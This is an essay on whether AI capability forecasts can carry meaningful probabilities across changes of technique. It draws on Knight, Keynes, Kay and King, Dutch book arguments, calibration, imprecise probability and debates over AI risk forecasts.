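# Forecasting AI capabilities across paradigm changes: calculable risk or radical uncertainty

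## Trends, paradigm changes and kinds of uncertainty

AI capability forecasters try to predict what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will first be able to do a particular thing. Most start with a capability trend, a series of measurements of what the best systems can do over time, such as their test scores or the length of the tasks they complete, and extend it. This works as long as the causes of the trend persist. But AI developers have several times replaced or added to their main technique for building systems, and a forecaster who extends a trend across such a change needs a reason to think the trend will continue. Economists studied much the same problem in business ventures and inventions in the 1920s and 1930s, and forecasters still use their vocabulary.

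A forecast can be a single figure or date. A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a stated event, or spreads probability over all the possible outcomes, and includes a rule for deciding afterwards which outcome occurred. One outcome cannot show that a probability forecast was right or wrong unless the stated probability was 0 or 1. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may still have judged the chances well. The usual check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. About 70% of the events to which she gave a 70% chance should happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and good calibration is weak evidence of skill by itself, since someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated without distinguishing the days when rain is more likely.

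### From spending to usefulness

Suppose somebody predicts that ten times more spending will produce a system able to do an accountant's job. The prediction depends on three relationships, any of which can fail while the others hold: between inputs and model error, between model error and test scores, and between test scores and practical ability.

The inputs are money, chips and algorithms. Money and chips provide compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Better algorithms get the same result from less calculation, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Google DeepMind paper, breaks down the growth of effective compute over the past decade. Each year, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing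 power, algorithms became about 3 times as efficient, and the industry spent about 2.5 times as much on hardware. Together these multiply to a little over 11, consistent with the paper's figure of at least tenfold growth a year.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen.

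Most people care less about the error itself than about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score may not change smoothly even when the error does. If a problem has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, solves about 11% of such problems. At 95% a step, it solves about 60%. A steady fall in the error can therefore look like a sudden jump in the scores, and later like a stall, because no score can pass 100%.

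Practical ability is even further removed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that two models from the end of 2025 were only incrementally better than their predecessors but crossed "an invisible capability line" that put many harder coding problems within reach. That is one person's impression, though programmers are fairly well placed to notice. Practical ability can also lag behind test scores. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports the view of Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, that by December 2024 models were acing a hard school mathematics competition but still lacked domain knowledge, context and practical execution, and that it took about two more years of work on those gaps to make them capable general assistants. Wang has a commercial interest in his larger claim that intelligence is no longer the obstacle, but less of one in his remark about the gap between passing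 an exam and doing a job.

Long extrapolations tend to merge the separate steps between cheaper computation and greater capability. The DeepMind analysis projects that a task needing $1 billion of compute today might need about $1,000 worth in ten years. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* (2026), rightly cautions that such figures extend past trends and are not firm predictions, and that even a huge increase in the number and speed of AI agents would not guarantee superhuman general intelligence. The projection concerns the price of computation. Whether anyone will know how to turn cheap computation into the ability in question is a separate uncertainty, and a change of technique matters most there.

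### What counts as a paradigm change

For a forecaster, a paradigm change is a change in the main technique by which developers build or improve AI systems, large enough that the old inputs may no longer predict results in the old way. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists the landmarks on the way to current language models. With small additions by way of explanation, they are:

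- **1950s:** neural networks, programs made of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Versions with several layers followed in 1967.
- **2010:** modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers on large amounts of data.
- **2017:** the transformer, the network design on which large language models rest.
- **2022:** chatbots trained on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.
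- **2024:** reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to work through long intermediate steps, so that more compute spent on answering improves the answer.

The list is reasonable, but it is one person's, and others divide the history differently. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which compiled the training compute of more than 100 milestone systems, has only three periods: one before deep learning, a deep learning era from about 2010, and a large-scale era from late 2015. The last began when companies started to train far bigger models, so it marks a change in budgets at least as much as in technique, and the paper presents that boundary with little confidence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy counts several "paradigm changes" within a single year in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025).

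Published definitions also leave it unclear what counts as a paradigm shift. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on the environments in which AI agents learn, includes any replacement or augmentation of the present neural paradigm by new architectures, world models (learned simulations of an environment) or test-time search (extra computation used to look for a better answer). On that wording, adding test-time search to a current system is a paradigm shift. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates paradigm shifts from the scaling of compute, models and data, and describes them as the discovery of new learning paradigms or of algorithms and architectures that need less data, compute or energy. Read literally, this includes an algorithm whose only advantage is that it uses less energy. The paper also leaves open whether today's paradigm can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly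 human-level ability across most intellectual work.

What counts as a paradigm change matters because forecasters use such lists to work out how often paradigms change. Each list serves as a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The three-era scheme has two breaks between 1952 and 2022, or one every 35 years. The later entries in Alexander's list come seven, five and two years apart. Taken at face value, Karpathy's count would give several a year. All three draw on much the same evidence, and the rates differ mostly because some writers sort it more coarsely than others.

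Alexander treats AI techniques as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back the next one must branch off. On his account, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects the first AGI to keep deep learning but drop the language model, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Both say that a new paradigm is needed, but they predict different ones.

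People who agree that a paradigm changed can still disagree about when. Willison (2025), in *2025: The year in LLMs*, dates the start of reasoning models to OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Karpathy dates the same development to 2025, when reinforcement learning on automatically checkable problems, such as mathematics and code, became a standard stage of training, added to the earlier stages. A bet on "the year of the next paradigm" would need to specify whether first release or general use counts. The gap between them can be long. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT.

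### Risk, uncertainty and radical uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) argued that hazards with known odds cannot explain why businesses make profits. Champagne makers know roughly what share of their bottles will burst, so they add the loss to their costs and pass it on to the customer. He concluded that profit must come from uncertainty that nobody can price this way, and he separated three kinds of probability to isolate it.

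A priori probability can be calculated without trials, as when someone who knows that a die is perfect works out the chance of a six. Statistical probability comes from counting. No one can deduce from first principles the chance that a building will burn, but an insurer can group roughly similar buildings and record how many do. An estimate is a judgment made when there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his works. He studies the figures, forms an opinion, and judges how good that opinion is, but he doesn't have enough similar decisions to calculate the odds from. Knight called what can be measured "risk", which includes the die and the burning buildings, and what cannot be measured "uncertainty". "Calculable risk" means risk in this sense.

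Knight saw "all gradations" between risk and uncertainty, from a uniform group of fire hazards to a wholly unique judgement, and thought that the pure extremes probably never occur. Because nothing is completely unlike everything else, one can always form a class by accepting a loose enough similarity. A forecaster can therefore calculate a frequency of transitions from any of the rival lists of AI paradigms, but its usefulness depends on how similar those transitions are.

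Two of Knight's other remarks bear more directly on forecasting than his distinction between risk and uncertainty. First, he wrote that even with insurers' statistics, any strong confidence that past proportions will continue depends on a prior judgement that the remaining differences between cases are due to chance. Extrapolating a trend depends on a similar judgement, and a paradigm change is a reason to withdraw it. Second, when events have too little in common to form a class, one can sometimes group a single person's judgements instead and ask how often that person has been right in a given field, which is close to what calibration measures. Knight accepted that this works "to some extent, though within narrow limits". Those limits matter here because a good record of predicting next month's test scores may not carry over to predicting inventions.

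In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. He said that roulette and the drawing of a Victory bond (a British government bond redeemed by lot) are not uncertain in his sense, that life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and that the weather is moderately so. He contrasted these with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the social position of private wealth-owners in 1970. For these he saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know." The invention is the example closest to AI, since when the transformer will become obsolete is the same type of question. The copper price is uncertain in his sense even though its possible values are easy to write down, because he saw no basis for weighting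 them.

Keynes added that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had the missing probabilities. One habit he described is treating the present as a much better guide to the future than past experience warrants, and ignoring possible changes whose nature is unknown. Anyone who extrapolates a trend without asking what has sustained it is doing the same.

In *Radical Uncertainty*, the economists John Kay and Mervyn King (2020) replace the distinction between risk and uncertainty with one between resolvable and radical uncertainty. Resolvable uncertainty is the kind we can remove by looking something up, such as the capital of Pennsylvania, or represent with a known probability distribution, such as the outcome of a roulette spin. Radical uncertainty is the kind we cannot resolve in either way. For Kay and King, it includes obscurity, ignorance, vagueness, ambiguity and ill-defined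 problems, and they stress that we often do not even know what kinds of things might happen. Rare events with well-defined odds, such as a long losing streak at roulette, do not count as radical uncertainty.

Radical uncertainty still leaves room for some knowledge of what may happen. King and Kay give the example of COVID-19. People knew that pandemics were likely, but they didn't know enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019.

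The terms calculable risk, uncertainty and radical uncertainty come from two different distinctions. Knight separated calculable risk from uncertainty, while radical uncertainty is paired with resolvable uncertainty. Resolvable uncertainty is broader than calculable risk because it also covers facts that someone can look up. Radical uncertainty includes most of what Knight called uncertainty, along with outcomes that no one could have listed. King elsewhere uses "risk" to mean the failure of a realistic expectation, a meaning unrelated to known odds. Whether any of these distinctions is sound is disputed. According to the CFA Institute, the mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held that people can attach subjective probabilities even to matters like those on Keynes's list.

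### Four unknowns

| What is unknown | Can one list the outcomes? | Knight | Kay and King |
|---|---|---|---|
| The throw of a fair die | Yes, six | A priori probability | Resolvable |
| The unpublished size of an existing model | Yes, a number | Estimate, or statistical if enough similar cases exist | Resolvable for its maker; arguable for outsiders |
| Next year's best score on a fixed test | Yes, 0 to 100% | Between statistical probability and estimate | Depends on whether the technique changes |
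| The date of a technique nobody has thought of | Dates yes, the technique no | Estimate | Radical |

Whether uncertainty counts as resolvable depends partly on who is asking. Engineers at the company can look up the model's size. An outsider can only infer it, perhaps from the price or speed of the service, and if other companies have disclosed the sizes of similar models, she can check how far such inferences usually miss. Kay and King's best-known story suggests that they might not call her uncertainty resolvable. Before the 2011 raid on the compound in Abbottabad, Osama bin Laden either was inside or was not, but the people who had to decide could not find out which. As King tells it, President Obama's advisers gave probabilities from 95% down to 30%, and Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

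For next year's test score there is usually a record. A forecaster can run a backtest, which means fitting the trend to older scores only and seeing how far it misses the later ones. The misses form a class of cases, and if developers keep to one technique the class is respectable. The difficulty is that they may not. The forecast then has two parts:

P(score above 80%) = P(no change) × P(above 80% if no change) + P(change) × P(above 80% if change)

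Suppose the backtest supports a probability of 90% for a one-year forecast if the technique doesn't change, and the forecaster gives a change a 20% chance. The case without a change contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the total probability. If she knows nothing about the other case, the total lies anywhere between 0.72 and 0.92, which is still a useful forecast. Over fifteen years, the chance of a change might be 90%, and the same ignorance would leave a range 90 percentage points wide, with almost no precision left. At both horizons, the chance of a change is an estimate in Knight's sense, based on a small and disputable reference class.

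A forecaster asked when an undiscovered technique will arrive cannot describe what she is forecasting. Kay and King point out that in 2000 nobody, including Steve Jobs, knew what a smartphone was, so nobody could have predicted smartphone sales in 2020. The forecaster can instead predict a proxy with a clear rule, for instance that by 2032 a system without a transformer will hold the top score on a named benchmark. People can bet on such a forecast, and it may be worth making, but it covers only possibilities that someone has already imagined.

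### Questions for a past forecast

We can learn little from a failed forecast until we know where it failed. For each one, we therefore ask what the forecaster predicted, what assumption the prediction depended on, what changed, what happened, and which kind of uncertainty the error involved.

Extrapolating a trend can fail when the paradigm changes. Suppose that in 2010 an analyst had the data later compiled in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which show the training compute of milestone systems doubling about every 18 months from 1952. If she had extended that trend to 2022, assuming researchers would keep adding compute at the same pace, she would have predicted eight more doublings, a 256-fold increase. But after deep learning arrived, compute doubled about every six months. That makes 24 doublings over the same twelve years, a roughly 17-million-fold increase,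 so her forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 65,000.

Better records of the years before 2010 would not have helped the forecaster, because the problem was in her formula rather than her data. This is model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a forecaster has the right formula. It is harder to say whether it was also radical uncertainty. Neural networks had existed since the 1950s, so she could have listed "neural networks start to work and everyone buys more chips" among the possible outcomes, but she would have had no run of similar cases from which to estimate its probability.

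## Can an unprecedented change have a probability?

An analyst in 2010 had no run of similar events from which to calculate the chance that deep learning would take over AI. Whether she could still have given it a probability depends on what a probability is. If it is a frequency, she could not. But between the world wars, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed another interpretation, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief, as revealed by her willingness to bet. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage set out axioms of rational choice from which such probabilities follow. Most economists accepted this interpretation. By the 1960s, as Kay and King recount, Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty and proposed to treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every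 conceivable event". On this view, a paradigm change can have a probability without a precedent, as long as someone has an opinion about how likely it is.

### The Dutch book argument

An opinion can be any number, so the subjective reading needs a reason why opinions should follow the rules of probability, such as the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 1. Ramsey's reason, mentioned only in passing, was that anyone who breaks these rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

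An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* can be applied to AI. Suppose a forecaster believes to degree 0.51 that a system without a transformer will top a named benchmark by 2032, and believes to the same degree that none will. If her degree of belief is the price she thinks fair for a bet that pays $1, she will pay 51 cents for each bet. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so she will have spent $1.02 to collect $1.

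Now suppose she gives each side 0.40. A bookmaker buys both bets from her for 80 cents, and she has to pay out $1 on one of them. Only prices that add up to 1 protect her whether the bookmaker buys or sells. More generally, it is a theorem that if betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss.

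The forecaster who says 0.40 for yes and 0.40 for no resembles someone who says "40% yes, 40% no, and for the rest I don't know". The bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit against her only if she must buy and sell each bet at the same price. People who know little about a subject usually want to sell a bet for more than they would pay for it. If she would pay at most 40 cents for either $1 bet and sell either for no less than 60, he can't guarantee a profit.

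Kay and King object to an earlier step in the argument. Rational people, they say, don't bet on most things. They neither know nor care which horse will win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup, and no bookmaker will profit from their ignorance, because they won't bet. They add that someone who offers you a bet probably knows something you don't. They quote Damon Runyon's story of a father who warns his son that if a stranger with a sealed deck of cards bets that the jack of spades will jump out and squirt cider in his ear, the son will lose if he accepts.

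Philosophers had made related objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person with inconsistent prices may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can refuse to bet if she does. Alan Hájek added the "Czech book", in which a generous stranger could take the other side of the same bets and hand her a sure gain. So losing money can't be what is wrong with her beliefs. Defenders of the betting argument can answer that the loss only exposes an inconsistency, since a forecaster who pays $1.02 for a guaranteed dollar has put two prices on the same thing. That version of the argument seems better, and it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to bet.

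The rules of probability can also be defended without bets. *Should we agree?*, a 2022 post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, distinguishes pragmatic arguments for these rules, like the Dutch book, from arguments about accuracy. One way to measure a forecaster's inaccuracy is to square the distance between each of her numbers and the truth (1 for what happened, 0 for what didn't) and add the squares. The forecaster with 0.51 on each side scores 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whichever side comes true. With 0.50 on each side she would score 0.5000, which is slightly more accurate in either case.

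Both arguments apply only to people who already assign probabilities, so someone who declines to assign one breaks no rule that either argument supports. The arguments also don't determine which probability is right. Giving an event a 1% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening is as consistent as giving each outcome 50%, and a forecaster can be consistent while knowing nothing about AI.

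### Scoring forecasts of single events

A more practical defence of subjective probabilities is that we can check them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run forecasting tournaments in which people assign probabilities to one-off political and economic events, which the organisers later score. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Over many questions, forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

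According to the science writer Tom Chivers (2020), the best teams in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project consistently beat CIA analysts and others. This is decent evidence that a probability for a unique event can be meaningful. Every election is unique in some respects, yet some people are measurably better than others at assigning probabilities to the outcomes.

But accuracy depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Chivers's example questions include whether Scott Morrison would cease to be Australia's prime minister before January 2021, which was less than a year away, and when California would reach 25 cases of COVID-19. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Forecasts of a new AI paradigm often cover longer periods than that.

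Both sides of the disagreement cite Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Molly Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), a reply to critics of AI risk forecasts, describes a question on Metaculus, the forecasting website where she worked, about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd's forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. King, in *Embracing Uncertainty*, gives the same invasion as an example of radical uncertainty and says it would have been pointless to attach probabilities to it.

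King is talking about the timing, scale and consequences of the war, while the Metaculus question was whether it would start within about a year. On that question, Metaculus was a better guide than the newspapers. This is a single case, and Hickman picked it after it had come out well. But it suggests that a narrow question about an event can be forecast even when the event as a whole is too open-ended.

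### Savage's small worlds

Savage himself limited his theory to what he called small worlds, in which you can list every situation you might face and the chance of each. He compared the theory to the proverb "look before you leap", and contrasted it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". He wrote that it was "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess by following the first proverb.

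In his chess example, the rules determine every possible game, but we don't have time to work through them all. Nobody can even list the possibilities for his other example, the picnic. A change of AI technique has some of both problems, but mostly the second, because more computing time would not have given an analyst in 2010 the idea of the transformer.

Kay and King object that economists applied a theory built for small worlds to recessions, wars and inventions. Savage's son Sam, a specialist in modelling uncertainty, partly agrees. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he accepts that nobody can model a large world the way one models a small one, but says that games and dice teach us about real uncertainty as a paper aeroplane teaches us about flight. The paper aeroplane looks less like an airliner than a plastic model does, but it flies. This is a fair defence of learning probability,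 but it doesn't show that a forecaster who has learned it can assign a good probability to an invention. Sam Savage doubts that even his own method of linking many small models would fully extend to large worlds.

### Ellsberg's urn and the weight of evidence

A person can lack probabilities even when she can list every outcome. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. He considered four bets on one marble drawn from it:

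| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $1 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $1 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $1 | $0 | $1 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | $0 | $1 | $1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III because they like to know the odds. But no single set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, blue and yellow, preferring I to II means that r is greater than b, while preferring IV to III means that b + y is greater than r + y, and so b is greater than r.

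The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern as robust in many experimental subjects, though some later experiments found it less often. Its interpretation is disputed. One explanation is that people reasonably distinguish known odds from unknown odds. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest instead that people are wary out of habit, because in ordinary life whoever offers a bet may have rigged it, as in the cider story. If so, subjects may have ordinary probabilities after all, including a probability of being cheated.

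Whichever is right, a probability of 50% can rest on very different amounts of knowledge. In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes used the term "weight of evidence" for how much relevant evidence there is, as opposed to which way it points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he also denied that every probability has a numerical value.

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them by the rules of probability, can reply that she does keep track of the weight of her evidence, because it affects how far new evidence moves her. Suppose two people each put the chance of heads at 50%, one after seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin and the other after seeing 5 in 10. Each also adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, a common way to start. If the next toss comes up heads, the first person moves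 to 50.05% and the second to about 53.8%.

This works for coins because one toss resembles the next. For a change of AI technique, she would first have to decide which past changes are similar enough to count together, and the rival lists of paradigms differ on that.

### "Something else happens"

The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Kay and King object that a forecaster who can't list the outcomes can't divide that total among them. Researchers have studied this problem under many names. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) mention "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics and "state space uncertainty" in philosophy.

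The usual answer is to add a catch-all hypothesis that covers whatever the list leaves out. Chivers points to the Good Judgment forecast for Bolivia's 2020 presidential election, which gave four named candidates 27%, 31%, 16% and 23%, and "Someone else or another outcome" the remaining 3%. He says that 3% may have been too small, but that this is an empirical question.

He is right that the sum works. For elections, the 3% can have some basis, because one can count how often an unlisted candidate won in many past elections. A forecaster of AI techniques could similarly collect old lists of "what comes next" and count how often the next big technique was missing from them. She would have few cases, but they would give her some evidence for how large her catch-all should be.

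A forecaster can't use the catch-all to predict anything in particular. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives an example in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Suppose someone two hundred years ago had to say whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. She might sensibly have set aside some probability for sciences that did not yet exist, but she had no way to think of computer science, so she could not have known what to expect from it.

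This causes trouble when evidence arrives. To revise a probability by Bayes's rule, you have to know how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Let a forecaster give 60% to "the present technique stays on top", 30% to a particular rival, and 10% to "something else". Then scores on a difficult test triple within a year. She judges that this had a 10% chance under the present technique and 20% under the rival. For "something else" she needs the chance that an unknown technique would triple the scores. Call it x:

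P(something else, given the jump) = 0.1x / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1x) = 0.1x / (0.12 + 0.1x)

The answer ranges from 0 if x is 0 to about 45% if x is 1. She started with a definite 10%, then learned something dramatic, and her estimate now depends almost entirely on a guess about something she can't describe. A committed Bayesian will supply the guess. Kay and King will say that she has made it up, and that running a simulation thousands of times with such guesses doesn't turn them into a probability distribution. They do grant that such exercises can show which assumptions matter, as the range from 0 to 45% does here.

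### A range in place of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians take a middle position, called imprecise probability, which lets a forecaster hold a set of probabilities instead of one. The set is like a committee whose members each have ordinary, consistent probabilities. If their probabilities for an event run from 40% to 60%, that range is the forecaster's opinion. It also describes the forecaster who would buy a $1 bet at 40 cents and sell it at 60, and whom the bookmaker couldn't lock into a loss. In Ellsberg's urn, her probability for red is 1/3 and her range for blue runs from 0 to 2/3.

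When evidence comes in, each member updates by Bayes's rule, and the updated probabilities form the new range. The range may widen, even though one would expect evidence to shrink it.

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight, so your probability for heads is 50%. You also have no idea whether a secret AI model is a transformer, so your probability that it is one ranges from 0 to 100%. Your friend, who knows both facts, tells you that the coin landed heads if and only if the model is a transformer. Your probability for heads therefore widens from 50% to the whole range from 0 to 100%. The same would happen if your friend told you that the coin landed heads if and only if the model is not a transformer. Philosophers call this dilation, and critics find it absurd that you can know in advance that either answer will leave you with a less definite opinion about the coin.

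Losing precision after learning something new may be less absurd than it looks. If a forecaster has a well-tested 50% probability for next year's benchmark result, and then learns that the result will depend on a new training method she knows nothing about, she should give up that precise estimate. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much wider class of theories allows this kind of loss, so it can't be an objection to imprecise probability alone.

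A range that never narrows is harder to defend. Suppose AI had gone through ten changes of technique, and capability trends had survived nine of them. A forecaster starts with a committee whose members include every possible degree of stubbornness. One member behaves as if she had already seen 1,000 earlier changes, with the trend surviving only one. After the ten real cases she counts 10 survivals in 1,010, so she puts the chance that the trend survives the next change at about 1%. A member with the opposite prejudice puts it at 99.8%. Other members are even more stubborn, so the full range stays at 0 to 100%, and no finite number of further cases will narrow it. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines this problem for people who want the committee to include every opinion compatible with the evidence.

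The simplest repair is to exclude members whose starting opinions are too resistant to evidence. If no member's starting opinion counts for more than two imaginary cases, nine survivals in ten give a range of 75% to 92%, and 90 in 100 give 88% to 90%. The range now narrows as evidence accumulates. With just two real cases, one on each side, it would be 25% to 75%, which is perhaps closer to the position of someone forecasting AI paradigms. But the forecaster has to choose the limit of two imaginary cases by judgement, since it doesn't follow from the data. Bradley still thinks the approach is worth keeping. He argues that ordinary probability does an acceptable job of staying consistent, learning from evidence and ignoring irrelevant differences in how we describe a problem, and that some versions of imprecise probability do a better one.

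Using a range of probabilities instead of a single number can also lead to bad decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone who gives an event a wide range of probabilities and is offered two bets in a row. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, but she might refuse both because each has an expected loss at one end of her range. Elga's principle is that a rational person would not refuse both, and he concludes that rational people need single probabilities. Chandler replies that a slightly weaker version of the principle is compatible with at least one form of imprecise probability.

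### From extinction to capabilities

The best-known argument against using probabilities in AI policy, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), concerns extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: inductively, from past cases; deductively, from a reliable theory; or subjectively, by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement and record. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI, because no past case resembles it closely enough, there is no theory like the one for asteroids, where astronomers combine physics with data on thousands of small impacts, and forecasters' judgements vary too widely. In one large tournament, a high estimate among AI experts was at least a hundred times a low estimate among skilled forecasters.

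How much of this applies to forecasts of what AI will be able to do?

The inductive objection largely goes away for next year's scores under a stable technique, because forecasters can backtest on past scores. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are "more achievable and meaningful", and would take a good record on such questions as evidence of skill. The objection partly returns when the technique changes, because AI has had only a handful of earlier transitions. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe similarity to past cases as a matter of degree, and those transitions are a much better guide to the next one than animal extinctions are to human extinction.

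The deductive objection applies almost unchanged to forecasts of AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of forecasters who assume that an AI with human-level abilities will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. A forecaster needs some assumption of this sort to derive the date of a capability without past cases of it, and no established theory provides one.

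Their most original argument is about track records. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart by their Brier scores would take about a trillion forecasts, so rewarding good judgement about one-in-a-million events is hopeless in practice.

Most questions about a change of technique aren't like that, because the probabilities in dispute are larger. Suppose the true chance of a change in each period is 20%, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 40%. After 50 independent periods, the first forecaster will have the better Brier score about 94% of the time, so the test is feasible. After six periods, she will be ahead only about 66% of the time, and the usual lists of AI paradigms have around six entries. The obstacle is this shortage of cases, which could ease over time if paradigms keep changing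 and people keep recording their forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also question what the milestones mean. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to human-machine "intelligence parity" before 2040. The two accept that figure, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In capability forecasting, as elsewhere, a precise definition makes a forecast easy to score but may remove the reason people cared about it.

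Hickman answers that numbers are useful even without a reference class. They are clearer than words like "negligible", and they let us track how opinions change and who is repeatedly wrong about AI in the short run. She imagines two people, one of whom puts extinction from AI at one in a million and the other at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, while the other, who had expected the attack, barely changes theirs.

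The numbers in her example are inconsistent. If the sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance, and extinction a one in a thousand chance if the attack happens, that path alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, so the total can't be one in a million. This helps her case, because we couldn't have found the mistake if the example had only said "very unlikely". But the mistake was easy to make, and someone who explains probabilities professionally made it. That weakens her case by giving some support to the suspicion that people who quote tiny probabilities often have no worked-out belief behind them.

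Ngo thinks many such arguments are misunderstandings about what a stated probability includes. Some people report the probability that their own model of the future implies, while others follow what he calls Knightian norms and first adjust for the chance that their model is missing something. He would express the result as "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", and would set Z based on the kind of evidence behind the model, such as how many successful predictions it has produced.

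Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 90% chance that some system will pass a test by 2030, and she sees a 30% chance that the model is wrong. She reports 63% true, 7% false and 30% Knightian. Ngo notes that people tend to round this off by adding the Knightian share to "false", so she says 63%. For the opposite claim, that every system will fail the test, the same rounding gives 7%. Her two answers add up to only 70%, so a bookmaker can again offer her a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. Ngo admits that the rounding is unprincipled. He would prefer people to describe their models and leave the numbers out.

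Commenters on Ngo's post raised other objections. One preferred to call it model error, and Ngo granted that "Knightian" makes the uncertainty sound irreducible when people have ways to reduce it. Another suggested that a forecaster should name the circumstances in which her model would break, but the reply was that sometimes we can't tell whether our present concepts will still make sense. The objection that matters most for forecasting is that model uncertainty has no built-in direction, so doubt about a forecast of rapid progress is not evidence of slow progress. If the model fails, the forecaster is left with whatever she would have believed without it, which could be anything.

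Chivers is the most critical of Kay and King's alternative to numbers. He agrees that people should be humbler about their models, but objects to the advice to say "I don't know" or "likely" instead. He points out that "likely" might mean 10% or 90%, which lets pundits escape when they are wrong. To estimate the chance of another global financial crisis within ten years, he would start from roughly two in the past century, which suggests 20% a decade, and adjust from there. *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Lies We Tell Ourselves about the Difference*, a review in Law & Liberty, adds that "I don't know" doesn't help someone who has to decide anyway, and asks how Kay and King know that the decisions made with models would have gone better without them.

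These are good criticisms of a blanket refusal to use numbers, but they are a weaker defence of any particular number. Chivers's 20% rests on two events and on the assumption that the coming decade will resemble the previous ten decades. That may be tolerable for financial crises, but anyone who forecasts AI paradigms this way has to defend the assumption before calculating a probability.

### What each side would accept as evidence

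A Bayesian who thinks probabilities can remain meaningful across a paradigm change should want to score forecasts published before such changes. Beating a crude base rate would suggest that the forecasters knew something about what was coming, but if outcomes they had given a 5% chance kept happening, they knew too little, if anything.

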